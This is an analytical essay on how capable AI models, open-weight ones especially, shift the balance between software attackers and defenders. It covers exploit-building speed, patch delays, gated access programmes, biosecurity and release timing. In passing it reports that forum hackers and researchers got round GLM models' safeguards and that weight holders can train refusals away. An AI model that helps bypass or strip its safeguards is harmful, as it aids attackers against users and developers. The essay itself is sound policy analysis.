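Keeping source code secret gives only limited protection. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 in a test on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. The slowest of the Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Nobody has shown that an open-weight model can do this on Windows, but judging by the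 measured lags, one may be able to within months.

### Getting fixes installed

A lead of several months protects users from flaws whose fixes they installed before attackers had a capable model. For flaws that developers fix later, the risk depends on how many days pass between the fix becoming visible and users installing it.

Suppose a developer releases an update every $T$ days, each fix becomes visible at a random time between two releases, and an attacker needs $e$ days to build an exploit, with $e$ less than $T$. If users install updates immediately, the attacker can use the exploit for an average of

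$$\frac{(T-e)^2}{2T} \text{ days}$$

With $e = 2$, that is about 12 days if updates come every four weeks and 1.8 days if they come weekly. Firefox and Chrome now both release updates weekly, so this part of the problem is shrinking. But an office that waits 30 days to install each update adds about 30 days to either figure, so the developer's schedule hardly matters there.

Many organisations wait to install fixes. Axios reports that most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet fixed. IT teams often need to test an update first in case it crashes something, and many updates require taking a system offline. Attackers are much quicker. Digital Today cites attacks on two programming tools, Langflow and Marimo, that began 20 hours and under 10 hours, respectively, after the flaws were disclosed.

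Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it updates itself. Even so, Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). For the slowest users, installation alone could take up the whole lead. A hospital with equipment it can't easily switch off is probably worse off than any of them.

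In response to the Epoch AI study, Mozilla plans to stagger some fixes so that an attacker who needs two flaws is less likely to see clues to both at once. It also keeps some tests private until the update ships, because a test written for a flaw can reveal how to trigger it. Thomas describes both measures in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. They make an attacker's work harder without requiring users to do anything, which is a big advantage because some users update slowly.

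### Who gets the better model?

The developer chooses who benefits from the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI now require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI said in September that it would limit the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, and it has reserved GPT-6 Cyber for a few security specialists.

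In *a year to fix security*, jyn writes that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, worked with foundations, governments and NGOs as well as large companies, and that the companies running them later sold these services as products.

Most small organisations don't need access. A dentist's office that uses Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes free, and would have no use for a model that searches browser code. People who maintain software with little money or staff do lose out. Small teams, sometimes volunteers, maintain LibreWolf, Waterfox and Pale Moon, browsers based on Firefox's code. ppb1701 writes in *271 that's the number they're telling you* that none of these teams had access to Glasswing, and that their users get Mozilla's fixes only when someone has time to merge them. This is one blogger's account, but the delay is inherent in maintaining a modified copy of another program.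 Users of these browsers also face a longer patch gap than Firefox users do, because Mozilla's fix is already public during the delay.

For maintainers like these, an open-weight model may be the first capable security tool they can get, and attackers get it on the same day. So some of the defenders who most need a lead have none, unless a larger organisation searches their code for them. Programmes such as Glasswing could solve much of this problem quite cheaply by checking small but widely used projects and sending fixes, as OpenAI did when it reported 304 critical flaws in Linux and proposed repairs. Somebody would still have to review the repairs, and volunteers may not have time.

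### Biology is different

Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker so strongly that even a better model is little help in defence. A leading model might help design a vaccine sooner, but the vaccine would still have to be tested, manufactured and given to millions of people. By contrast, a developer can copy a software fix to millions of computers within hours.

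Preparation can still help, though much of it doesn't depend on having the better model. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She says she isn't an expert and means these as a sketch. In biology, a lead is therefore valuable mainly for the time and warning it gives. How much time is unclear, because the cyber lag doesn't carry over to biology.

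It's also unclear how far models have crossed a harmful threshold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. But a randomised trial with 153 novices, which tested hands-on work rather than knowledge, found no significant difference on its main outcome between those who had help from mid-2025 models and those who had no AI help.

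The trial is better evidence about novices than exam questions are, but it can't rule out a real effect. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 15% succeed with it, a trial with about 76 people in each group would show a significant difference only around half the time. The models tested are also more than a year old, and the result doesn't apply to trained biologists, who may be able to use advice that a beginner can't. The trial is a reason to doubt that AI had already made beginners dangerous in mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about late 2026.

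If a model does cross the threshold, open weights make misuse harder to detect. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that nobody can monitor or block what people do with a model on their own hardware. Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights either, so if a released model turns out to help attackers exploit software, the danger lasts until people have fixed the flaws. In biology the danger might not end, so the case for delaying a release is much stronger there.

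### Does broad access help defenders or attackers more?

Open-weight models let defenders search private code without sending it to another company or applying for permission, which restricted programmes can't easily match. In a test by the firm A Security, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in test web applications, at 81 cents per confirmed flaw, while five closed models found fewer at $9.54 or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test included no Anthropic models, and the costs leave out parts of the process, but a small firm with a website could probably afford such a check every month.

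The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that strict limits on access are expensive and hard to enforce because AI has no physical bottleneck as easy to control as enriched uranium.

Attackers, meanwhile, are clearly interested. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Even much stronger safeguards would matter less than the comparison with Claude suggests, because people who have a model's weights can often train its refusals away.

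Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, thinks that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Broad access probably helps defenders who can do this, such as a company that controls its own website and can repair it the same afternoon. It probably harms those who can't, such as an organisation that runs other people's software and updates it every few months, because a tool that finds flaws doesn't help them and attackers are getting faster. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance, which would be hard to judge without knowing how many organisations are in each group.

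A short delay before releasing weights would help the slower group and do little harm to the faster one. Z.ai waited two weeks while selected security partners tested GLM-5.3, much less than the 90 days developers customarily get to fix one flaw. A three-month delay, with early access for small maintainers as well as large companies, would be a more serious attempt to use the interval. It would work only until another developer published an equally capable model, which might happen soon because several companies are close together in capability.
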